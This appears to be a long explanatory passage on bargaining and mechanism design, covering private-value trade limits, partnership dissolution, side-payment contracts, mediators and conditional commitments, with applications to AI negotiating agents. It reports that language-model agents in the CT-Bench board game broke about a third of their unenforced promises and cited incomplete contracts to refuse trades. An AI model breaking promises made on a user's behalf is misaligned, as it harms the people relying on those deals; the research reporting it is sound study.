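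### Dividing ownership

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, one party owns the whole object and the other owns none. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) covers assets with several owners, such as a farm that siblings have inherited. Each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to them, and all the values come from the same distribution. The partners want the one who values the asset most to buy out the rest.

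Sharing ownership helps because a partner does not know in advance whether they will buy or sell. Someone who exaggerates their value will get more if they sell, but may win the asset and pay too much for it. These incentives offset each other, and they cancel exactly for a partner whose chance of winning equals their present share. That partner needs no extra payment to be honest.

With two partners whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the same calculation as before shows how much this saves. A partner with share *r* and value *v* needs at least (*v* − *r*)²/2 more than their share is already worth to them. Averaged over all values and added across both partners, this comes to (1 − 3*r*(1 − *r*))/3. Giving the asset to whoever values it more creates an average gain of 1/6, however the shares are divided.

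| Larger partner's share | Gain needed to keep both honest | Gain available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 70% | 0.123 | 0.167 |
| 79% | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 90% | 0.243 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Two partners can therefore separate efficiently if neither owns more than about 79 percent. For *n* partners with values from this distribution, the condition is that the sum of *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup> over all partners is at most *n*/(*n* + 1), where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the share of partner *i*. With 20 partners the largest possible share is 82 percent, and with 200 it is 88 percent. Cramton and colleagues also prove that, for every distribution of values they consider, equal shares allow efficient separation and sole ownership does not.

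Cramton and colleagues designed a bidding game that achieves the efficient result whenever any procedure could. The highest bidder gets the asset, and every partner pays their own bid minus the average of the others' bids. With two partners, the winner pays the loser the difference between the two bids. Partners with large shares also receive a payment beforehand, because the bidding treats everyone alike. Someone has to know the distribution of values to set these payments, which the researchers admit is a drawback. A simpler auction avoids this problem by dividing the winner's payment equally among all the partners, but it works only when their shares are close to equal. In the two-partner example, the larger share can be at most about 58 percent.

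This changes the lesson of the Coase theorem, because the initial allocation of rights affects only who gets how much when everyone knows everyone's values, but can determine whether an efficient deal is possible at all when values are private. Cramton and colleagues took their question from a US Federal Communications Commission plan to give away mobile phone licences by lottery. Before the draw, *n* applicants in effect own 1/*n* of a licence each, and they could use the bidding game to find the one who values it most. After the draw, one applicant owns the whole licence, and no resale procedure can guarantee that it reaches the firm that values it most. Holding the lottery and relying on resale is therefore worse than letting the applicants bargain first.

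More traders can also help. Cramton and colleagues cite a result by Gresik and Satterthwaite for markets in which each trader wants to buy or sell one unit. With six buyers and six sellers and the same distribution of values, the best procedure captures 99.31 percent of the gains.

### Paying for honesty

A third party can also make up the shortfall. Suppose the buyer and seller report their values to the third party, who lets them trade whenever the reported *v* is above the reported *c*. The buyer pays *c*, the seller receives *v*, and the third party covers the difference. Neither party's report affects the price they pay or receive, so neither can gain by lying, and every worthwhile trade takes place.

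In the standard example, the subsidy averages 1/6 per meeting, which equals the entire gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough. Compared with the best procedure that needs no subsidy, it increases the total gain by only 5/192, or about 0.026, so the third party pays more than six dollars for each extra dollar of gains. The traders receive that money, so it isn't wasted, but few sponsors would want to provide it. The traders could also collude to cheat the sponsor by reporting a value of 1 and a cost of 0.

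A third party with its own interests may make things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated what a profit-maximizing broker would do if the parties could trade only through it. In the example, this broker lets them trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. The total gain falls to half of what is possible, and the broker keeps half of that gain.

The traders can fund the subsidy themselves if they commit before they learn their values. Each then expects to gain 1/6 from the subsidised procedure, so each would agree to pay half of the subsidy, 1/12, in advance. Once the values are known, a buyer with a value below about 0.41 would refuse to pay this fee because it would exceed the buyer's expected gain. Firms that expect to trade with each other for years might therefore benefit from agreeing on a procedure early, before any of them knows what it will want to buy or sell.

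People don't always respond to such payments as the theory predicts. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, studied a bonus that bargainers receive if they reach a deal. A large enough bonus makes an honest bid each player's best choice whatever the other does. Earlier experiments had found that the bonus increased efficiency but people still misstated their values, and Parco and Murphy found that this misstatement persisted.

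### Talking before bidding

In theory, letting people talk before they bid cannot raise the 84 percent ceiling, because the theorem covers every procedure, including those that allow conversation. But Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let people talk before a sealed-bid trade of this kind and found that they did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face. In a related experiment, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication*, found that bargainers who could communicate did better than economic theory predicts.

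Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to "dyadic strategies", in which the buyer and seller agree on a single price that reflects both of their values and then both bid it. This removes the gap between their bids, which prevents small trades. McGinn and colleagues emphasise disclosure and reciprocity, where one person reveals something and the other responds in kind.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that people lie whenever they gain from it. Someone who tells the truth because the other person did, or because they dislike lying to someone's face, gives up money that the theorem assumes they would take. The experiments are evidence that many people do this for laboratory stakes, but they are weaker evidence about professional negotiators with more to lose.

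The kind of conversation matters too. In *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, Sopher and Sopher (2012) had strangers trade over a computer network, with values between 0 and 100. In some sessions the traders could exchange typed messages, either before or after they learned their own values. In others they could opt in to an agreement to report their values, trade if there was a gain, and divide it equally. The traders' true values were revealed after the trade, so nobody could profit from a false report. The table gives the share of the possible gains that the traders captured.

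| | Without chat | With chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed bids, chat before learning values | 73% | 81% |
| Sealed bids, chat after learning values | 73% | 70% |
| Sharing agreement, choice before learning values | 87% | 90% |
| Sharing agreement, choice after learning values | 82% | 84% |

Typed chat helped only when it took place before the traders learned their own values and costs. Without chat, a buyer with a value of 60 would typically bid an estimated 51 or so and a seller with a cost of 40 would ask for about 47, so they would trade. If they had chatted after learning these numbers, the buyer would bid about 44 and the seller would ask for about 58, so they would not. Traders seem to have used the conversation to take tougher positions. However, Sopher and Sopher ran only one session of each type, with 14 to 20 people, and described their results as preliminary.

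There is also evidence from a real market. On May 23, 2016, eBay Germany began to let buyers and sellers attach messages to their price offers on its desktop site but not in its mobile app. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues compared how negotiations changed on the two platforms. Among people who used messages because the site now offered them, the rate of failed negotiations fell by 14 percent. The effect grew over about four weeks and then levelled off, apparently as users learned what to write. Encouragingly, messages helped even without the face-to-face contact that helped most in the laboratory.

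Bargainers can also reveal information through their offers. In *Experimental Evidence on Semistructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Comola and Fafchamps compared several forms of free bargaining with a sealed-bid auction, in a market where buyers had private values for different goods. The least restrictive form doubled the proportion of deals, because participants used gradual bids to find an agreement.

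### Looking for joint gains

Most negotiations concern more than a price. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) extends the models of Myerson and Satterthwaite and of Cramton and colleagues to two agents who negotiate over two assets. When there are several issues, the parties can fail to reach an agreement, or they can sign one that wastes some of the gains.

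Suppose two firms are splitting up a joint venture that owns patents and a factory. The patents are worth 8 to firm A and 3 to firm B, and the factory is worth 2 to A and 7 to B. If they divide both assets equally, each firm gets 5. If A takes the patents and B takes the factory, A gets 8 and B gets 7. But A may not want to admit how little it values the factory, because hiding this could let it demand something in return for giving the factory up.

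Negotiators have developed procedures to find such trades. One is the single negotiating text, which Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. A mediator writes a draft agreement and asks each side what is wrong with it, without asking either to accept anything or make a concession. The mediator revises the draft in response and repeats the process until no further improvement seems possible, then asks both sides for a yes or no. In the example, both firms would object to an equal division of the assets, but A would complain mostly about the patents and B mostly about the factory, so the mediator would know what to change.

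The standard illustration is the 1978 Camp David summit, where American mediators took Egypt and Israel through about 23 drafts in 13 days. The agreement held, but one successful summit cannot show how much the procedure contributed. The United States also gave both countries a great deal of aid in connection with the peace treaty that followed.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, proposed the post-settlement settlement in 1985. The parties first negotiate and sign an agreement. They then let a third party look for another agreement that both would prefer, and either party can veto the change and keep the original. In effect, the signed deal becomes the new disagreement point. Once the firms have agreed on 5 each, A can reveal that it hardly cares about the factory and still be sure of getting at least 5.

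Raiffa's proposal is well argued, but it has limits. The swap creates a further gain of 5, and the firms may misstate their values again to get more of it. A firm that expects a second round may also hold out for a better position in the first. In a bargain over a single price, the procedure adds nothing once the parties have a deal, because any sale that both accept is already efficient. A post-settlement settlement can limit the damage, since the parties keep the first agreement if the search for a better one fails.

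Ignorance may sometimes make it easier to search for a mutually beneficial agreement. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* quotes Young's (1989) argument that negotiators who don't know where the Pareto frontier lies have a reason to explore options together, whereas those who do know immediately start to fight over which point on it to choose. Young accepts that the explorers may miss some possible gains, but he expects them to have fewer long stalemates.

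### Agents that can prove what they know

Missing information limited the gains in Anthropic's Project Swap, in which AI agents traded for people. Software might reduce this problem if agents could prove things about themselves that people can only assert. The theorem depends on a buyer with a high value being able to imitate one with a low value. If the parties can verify each other's values, imitation fails, and the sharing agreement in Sopher and Sopher's experiment achieves every worthwhile trade between the people who join it, though on average only 55 percent of pairs joined.

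Confidentiality alone would not be enough. Two agents would still have a reason to lie to a secure program that reveals only whether a deal is possible and at what price, just as the parties in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof have a reason to lie to a coordinator that keeps every report secret. Even a mediator that acts for both parties needs their true values.

An agent that can choose what to prove may end up revealing everything. Suppose everyone knows that an object is worth 1 to the buyer, and the seller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The parties split the gain equally, based on what the buyer believes about the cost. If no seller proves anything, the buyer assumes an average cost of 0.5 and offers 0.75. A seller with a cost of 0.8 would refuse, and a worthwhile trade would fail. By proving their cost, they can get 0.9. Every seller with a cost above 0.5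 also gains by proving it, so the buyer concludes that a silent seller has a cost below 0.5 and lowers the offer to 0.625. Now every seller with a cost above 0.25 prefers to prove it. This continues until the buyer takes silence to mean a cost of 0. Economists call this unravelling, and it leads to efficient trade without anyone requiring disclosure.

Unravelling stops if the buyer thinks that some sellers cannot prove their cost, because sellers with low costs can then hide among them. Agents would therefore need a common standard of proof that everyone knows the others can meet.

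Recent work on AI bargaining has focused on proving what an agent will do. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two agents that can make credible commitments and verify each other's bargaining programs, for instance through a server that both trust. It assumes that the agents have no private information, so it does not test whether the theorem would still apply to them. According to the paper, adding private information would probably not change which measures against conflict between AI systems look most promising. That may be true of measures that make a failed negotiation less destructive, but it is doubtful for ordinary trade. Proof that an agent will pay any price up to $70 shows only that its user entered that limit. A user who values the object at $80 can still understate its value in the agent's instructions.

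Agents from different developers may also disagree about how likely each value is, whereas the theorem assumes they agree. Center on Long-Term Risk warns that separately trained systems could hold different prior beliefs, so that one makes a threat it considers credible and the other takes it for a bluff. A procedure designed for one set of beliefs could then lose more than the 16 percent lost in the standard example.

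## How do contracts and side payments make efficient outcomes stable?

When parties cannot count on each other to carry out a deal, a contract can solve the problem with side payments, which are transfers between them that depend on what they do and leave their total payoff unchanged. Working out which payments would make people cooperate is easy, but it is harder to explain why self-interested parties would agree to those payments rather than others, or what happens when the contract doesn't cover the situation they end up in.

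### Paying the cooperator

In the prisoner's dilemma from the start, a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a lone defector pays *t* to the cooperator. Their payoffs are now:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| A defects | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, cooperating is at least as good for A once *t* reaches 1, and the same holds for B. When *t* is exactly 1, each player's payoff depends only on what the other does, so all four outcomes are Nash equilibria. When *t* is above 1, cooperation is strictly dominant, meaning that it is each player's best choice whatever the other does, so both cooperate and neither makes the payment.

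A payment of 1.5 also gives the two players the same payoff in every outcome, since both end up with 1.5 if one defects alone, so they have nothing left to disagree about. If a player defects by mistake, the contract gives the money to the player who was harmed, whereas a fine would take it away from the pair.

Side payments also let A and B share the gains differently. Without them, (2, 2) is the only outcome in which the payoffs add up to 4. If the contract also requires B to pay A 0.5 when both cooperate, they get (2.5, 1.5). The penalty *t* for defecting alone must then be above 1.5, because B would get 3 − *t* by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. In general, if B pays *s* after mutual cooperation, *t* must be above 1 + *s*. The players can divide the 4 in any way that gives each of them more than 1, so the frontier moves outward everywhere except at (2, 2).

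This calculation assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to both players, and that a court or another third party can see who defected and make them pay.

### Promises that backfire

The Coase theorem suggests that A and B would find such a contract by themselves if bargaining cost nothing. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) tested this reasoning by modelling how the players choose their promises. Before the game, each player announces what they will pay the other in each possible outcome. These promises are binding and public, and neither player needs the other's consent to make them. The players then choose their actions.

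Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two people can each contribute to something that benefits both. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and a second adds 3. Contributing costs the contributor 5. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4.

There is an obvious remedy. Each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, and then neither can gain by holding back. But if B makes this promise, A has a better reply. A can promise to pay B 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes. With both promises in place, the payoffs are:

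| | B contributes | B does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A's promise to pay B if A contributes cancels more than half of the reward that B offered, so A now does better by not contributing, whatever B does. B can see this and contributes anyway, since 0.1 is better than nothing. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

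Either player can always cancel the other's promises. A, for example, can promise to return everything B has promised, and then add whatever promises suit A best. If A were the only one making promises, A could get almost 3 by holding back and paying B just over 1 to contribute. An equilibrium in which both contribute would therefore have to give each player at least 3, but there are only 4 to share. Jackson and Wilkie show that in every equilibrium of this example, the players choose their promises at random and the result is inefficient.

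This doesn't happen in every prisoner's dilemma. In the running game, the total is also 3 if A defects and B cooperates. But B could get 1 by defecting too, so A has to leave B at least 1 and can keep no more than 2, which A already gets from mutual cooperation. If each player promises to pay the other 1.5 if they alone defect, neither can gain by changing their promise. In the contribution game, B would get 0 by defecting too, so A can leave B with less. Jackson and Wilkie give a similar pair of examples and conclude that whether voluntary offers solve a prisoner's dilemma depends on its exact payoffs.

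Promises can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that existed without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If A swerves and B goes straight, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If A goes straight and B swerves, A gets 2 and B gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. The first outcome has the highest total and is an equilibrium. But A can promise to pay B 20 if A swerves and B goes straight. The promise commits A to going straight, because swerving could now leave A with −19, which is worse than crashing. B then has to swerve, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

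A similar comparison, between what each player could secure through promises and what they have to share, explains several of Jackson and Wilkie's economic cases. Unilateral promises are enough when only one party's actions affect the other, as with Coase's uphill landowner. They are also enough for two firms that compete on price and want to keep prices at the monopoly level. Each firm promises to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts the rival's monopoly price. Neither can then secure more than the half it already gets by changing its own promise. This outcome is efficient for the firms, though their customers pay more. If the firms instead choose how much to produce, each could secure at least 80 percent of the monopoly profit by being the only one to make promises, so they cannot both be satisfied. Shared resources such as fisheries usually have the same problem.

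Earlier theorists, including Hal Varian, had reached more hopeful conclusions because they allowed fewer kinds of promise. If players can only offer to reward the other's cooperation, A cannot make the promise that cancels B's offer. James Andreoni and Varian tested a restricted scheme like this in a 1999 experiment. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, participants could offer to pay each other to cooperate. The offers increased cooperation, but many participants still defected. Theory predicts full cooperation under this scheme, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect better than the predicted size.

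### Escrow, signatures and small steps

Jackson and Wilkie found that promises work much better with three or more players. Any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game can then be an equilibrium of the game with promises.

The contribution game shows why. B could promise to pay A 100 unless B does the same as A. The promise is meant to deter A from holding back, since B would then hold back too, but A can buy B out of it by offering 101.1 if B contributes alone. B pays A 100 and receives 101.1, so the exploitation still costs A only 1.1. If there is a third person with no stake in the game, B can instead promise to pay 100 to each of the other two. A would then have to offer B more than 201 and would get only 100 back, so exploiting B would cost A more than 101 and no longer be worthwhile.

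The third person is in effect an escrow agent, who holds a deposit and returns it only if the depositor does as agreed. This works as long as the agent doesn't side with one of the players, since A and the agent could together refund everything B owes them. It also requires promises much larger than anything at stake in the game.

Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, questioned both the unlimited promises and the assumption that players accept every payment. The right to refuse payments does not solve the problem by itself. In the contribution game, A can refuse all payments from B and promise B 1.5 if B alone contributes. B then gets 0.5 rather than 0, and A gets 2.5.

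The solution is for each player to declare that they will accept payments only if the other has made exactly the offer they expect. If A makes a different promise, B's refusal cancels it and both fall back to a payoff of 0. With two players, this is enough to make any efficient outcome an equilibrium if it gives both at least what they would get without promises. With more players, the payments must also depend on everyone accepting. Yamada shows that this version can work even if nobody may promise more than they earn in the game.

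Ordinary contracts work similarly, because a contract binds nobody until both parties have signed the same text. In the running game, A and B would sign a document that sets *t* at 1.5, and if either changed a clause, there would be no contract and they would get 1 each. The parties also need to prevent later side deals. Jackson and Wilkie point out that someone who has signed a contract may still want to make a further promise that undoes part of it, so it helps if the contract excludes other contracts between the same people. Another remedy is to split the total payoff evenly in every outcome, as *t* = 1.5 does in the running game, so that neither player can gain from a promise that lowers the total.

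Geffner and colleagues found a way to use promises that bind as soon as someone makes them. Players make promises over many rounds, with a cap on how much each player can add per round. After each round, they continue only if everyone agrees. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far. Players can also promise to destroy money instead of paying it to someone.

In one example, A and B each choose X or Y. Each gets 0 if both choose X and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose Y, A gets 10 and B gets −3. This last outcome has the highest total, but B would never agree to it without compensation. If A makes a single offer, A has no reason to promise more than 1. That raises B's payoff from −3 to −2, which is just enough to keep B from switching to X but leaves B worse off than with no deal.

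Suppose instead that the cap is 1 and A promises 1 more in each of six rounds. After these promises, the players get 4 and 3 if both choose Y. If anyone departs from this plan, the promises stop and both choose X. The cap makes this threat credible because a player who switches from X while the other stays loses 2, which is more than a single new promise of 1 can make up. Either player would get no more than 0 by departing. Geffner and colleagues compare this to disarmament in small steps, where neither side is ever exposed enough to invite an attack.

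Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach every outcome that has the highest possible total payoff and is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game. But they note that players may not reach an outcome just because it can be an equilibrium. Many divisions are possible, and players may disagree about which they want, as in Nash's demand game, so they suggest fixing a default, such as an equal split. They also argue that a bad equilibrium cannot be much worse than the original game, because anyone can stop after the first small round. This is an advantage over unlimited promises, though it doesn't guarantee the best result.

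### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

All of these models let the players agree before anyone has spent anything, but often one party has to pay a cost first and collect the benefit later. Suppose a supplier can spend $30 on a mould for a part that is worth $50 to one manufacturer and nothing to anyone else. Together they would gain $20. But once the supplier has bought the mould, it can't recover the $30, and the two bargain over $50, with neither getting anything if they fail to agree. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give them $25 each. The supplier foresees that it would lose $5, so it doesn't buy the mould. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

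The parties can avoid the hold-up problem by agreeing on a price of $40 before the supplier spends anything, which gives each of them a gain of $10. But the contract has to describe the part well enough for a court to tell whether the supplier delivered it. If it doesn't mention the finish, for example, the manufacturer can reject the part over its finish and demand a lower price, and the problem returns. Payments can only depend on things that someone can check, even in models with private information. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), for instance, payments depend on facts and actions that are revealed after the parties commit.

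Real contracts are always incomplete in this sense, because nobody can foresee every situation or afford to write a clause for each one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), point out that human contracts work anyway because courts and social norms fill the gaps. An employer who pays a worker for each box they carry across a room does not need a clause about the vase in the way. The worker knows they shouldn't knock it over, and a court would agree. A robot rewarded for each box lacks this knowledge unless someone supplies it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the robot's reward function to an incomplete contract with no courts or norms to fill its gaps.

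AI agents that make contracts with each other may likewise follow the exact wording and miss what both users obviously meant. A very precise contract leaves less to interpret, but its terms may no longer fit if circumstances change.

### Contracts between AI agents

Early work on contracts between AI agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Andreas Haupt and colleagues (2024) let such agents agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions set out in advance. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. They also tested the method in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. Contracts apply only once the agents agree to them, which avoids the unilateral promises that cause problems in Jackson and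 Wilkie's model.

An outside party can also make the payments. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, trained a separate planning agent to reward and punish two learners. The learners learned to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have learned to defect. In some of these games, they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off. In others, they needed the planner to stay on, though the rewards it had to hand out shrank over time.

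Agents that use a large language model can negotiate their own contract terms. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four institutions and found that contracts and mediators were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) examines how the form of a contract matters. It notes that the agents in Haupt and colleagues' work bargained only over a number in a fixed contract, much like choosing *t*. In its own test, CT-Bench, the agents decide what the contract covers.

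CT-Bench is a board game for two players, Red and Blue. Both start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a red or blue square, a player has to give up a chip of that colour, but Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Together, the two players can earn at most 140 points.

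Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20, each player needs two chips from the other. The remaining 40 are asymmetric, because Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In one version of the game, players swap chips on the spot, and in another they promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. Nothing forces them to keep these promises, so a player who already has what they need can refuse to pay, which is a hold-up problem. Without contracts, the models broke 32 percent of their promises, though this ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

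Before the game starts, the players can negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A coded trading contract lists the squares each player will pay for on the other's behalf. A separate AI model, the judge, turns the negotiation into a structured list, and both players have to accept it. The game then makes the payments automatically, and a player who can't pay scores 0.
- A natural-language trading contract covers the same kind of deal, but the only record is the conversation itself. The judge rereads it at each move and decides whether the deal applies.
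- A coded points contract transfers up to 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to the other. This is the closest to the side payments in the theory, since it gives each player a stake in the other's success.

The table shows the average results for six models. Joint reward is the share of the 140 points that the players earned.

| | Joint reward, with promises | Both reach the goal, with promises | Joint reward, with swaps | Both reach the goal, with swaps |
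| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 | 65% |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 | 66% |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 | 71% |
| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 57% | 0.73 | 53% |

Coded trading contracts raised the joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 when the players otherwise had to rely on promises, but only from 0.81 to 0.84 when they could swap chips directly. We would expect this in theory, because players who exchange chips at the same moment have less need for a contract to enforce the trade.

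The effect varied widely between models, and contracts mostly helped those that cooperated poorly without them. With promises, coded trading contracts raised the joint reward from 0.52 to 0.82 for the smaller Qwen model, from 0.66 to 0.90 for the larger one and from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1. The other three models already scored between 0.84 and 0.97 without contracts and hardly changed.

The exact numbers are only a rough guide. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the results don't show what happens when a model that keeps its promises meets one that breaks them. All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Each model played each board once with each type of contract, except that GPT-4.1 played each board five times in the version with promises. The contracts cost nothing to make, and the game enforced the coded ones perfectly.

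On the asymmetric boards, coded trading contracts raised the average reward of Blue, the weaker player, by 68 percent and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have demanded more, since Blue often gets nothing without help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble working out which squares to ask for and settled for balanced deals. In 49 percent of the coded trading contracts on these boards, both players agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

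With coded trading contracts, both players beat the scores they could have reached without any interaction on only 6 percent of the asymmetric boards. With points contracts, they did so on 10 percent, and with promises alone, they never did. In principle, a points contract should solve this problem, because Blue can give Red points for helping. But although the models could enforce a deal, they were not very good at designing one. In 39 percent of the points contracts on these boards, only one player was due to receive anything.

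Information also affected the division. In an additional test with GPT-4.1 on asymmetric boards, Red negotiated an average net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's situation and 5.1 when they couldn't. Knowing how much Blue depended on the deal let Red demand more points for it. Red also made the opening offer in every negotiation and secured about 60 percent of the points even on boards where neither player had an advantage.

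Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract. On the boards where both players need help, both reached the goal in 46 percent of games with promises and a natural-language contract, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with a coded trading contract. The judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, so its errors don't explain the gap. The players also agreed to about as much under both kinds of trading contract, covering about 1.3 squares each, although each needed two chips from the other.

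They therefore had to make further deals during the game, but with natural-language contracts they made only half as many, 0.7 per game instead of 1.4. The agents cited the contract in 94 percent of their refusals to trade under natural-language contracts, compared with 74 percent under coded ones. They treated an incomplete contract as complete. A human trader one chip short of the goal would probably have asked for another.

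## What can mediators and conditional commitments achieve without payments?

Side payments only work if the parties have something to transfer that both value, and if the law allows the transfer. Two legislators, for example, can't legally pay each other for votes. Without payments, a player can still let a third party choose for them, or commit to a plan that depends on what the other player has committed to. Neither method changes the payoffs of the original game, yet either can make mutual cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

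### Handing over the move

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz (2009) studied mediators, third parties to which players may delegate their choice. A mediator follows a rule that everyone knows in advance, and its actions depend on which players have delegated. It has no power over players who choose for themselves.

Suppose a mediator in the running game cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The payoffs are then:

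| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates or defects without the mediator, A gets the same by delegating as by defecting. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than defecting and always better than cooperating directly, so A needs to trust only the mediator, not B. Joint delegation is a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2), because a player who switches alone gets at most 1.

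Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, because if B defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. But a player who sees any chance that the other will delegate should delegate too.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a mediator "minimal" if players can tell it only that they are joining. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that if some mediator can make it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, a minimal mediator can produce the same result.

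With more players, the mediator has to require everyone to delegate. In a three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player gets 1.5 if all three contribute to a common good and 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. If the mediator contributed for any two players who delegate, the holdout would get 2, so each player would rather be the holdout. If it contributes only when all three delegate, a lone holdout gets 1, so all three do better by joining. Two players can't gain by leaving together either, because neither could then get more than 1.5. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in this kind of stability against groups. However, one stubborn or careless player can keep everyone from getting the gain.

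*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) introduces a mediator that starts from what the players would have done anyway. Each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running game, the mediator intervenes only when both players have allowed changes and both submitted "defect". It then changes both actions to "cooperate". If one player submitted "cooperate" and the other "defect", it changes nothing, because any change would hurt the defector.

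### Why advice is not enough

In the 1970s, the economist Robert Aumann analysed a weaker kind of go-between, now called a correlation device. It randomly draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their own action. The players can ignore this advice. If each player does best by following it when the others do, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

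Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which advice alone can raise both parties' payoffs. Two parties choose a format for their negotiating agents, either free-form language or a structured protocol. They get 5 and 3 respectively if both choose language, 3 and 5 if both choose the protocol, and −2 each if their choices differ. In one equilibrium they choose at random, pick different formats about half the time and average only 11/12 each. A device that flips a coin and recommends the same format to both gives each of them 4 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, because their formats would then differ.

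In the prisoner's dilemma, this device would achieve nothing. Each player still does better by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

If A refuses to delegate to a mediator, the mediator switches B's action from cooperating to defecting. When a mediator only recommends actions, B doesn't know that A has ignored a recommendation, so B acts as before.

Advice can still help when many players each have private information. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) examines mediators for this case, including weak ones whose suggestions players can ignore. With the mediator, players can reach outcomes that would be equilibria if they all knew each other's circumstances. But if the full-information game is a social dilemma, those equilibria are inefficient.

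### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Players can do without a shared mediator if each can make a conditional commitment, a binding plan to act in a way that depends on the other party's commitment. Shops do this when they promise to match any competitor's price. According to research cited in *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), price-matching promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

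Conditional promises can also contradict each other. Suppose two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma if A commits to copying B's action and B commits to doing the opposite of A's. If both commit to copying, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, and nothing determines which one occurs.

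Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A shop's advertisement then has to specify a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might publish.

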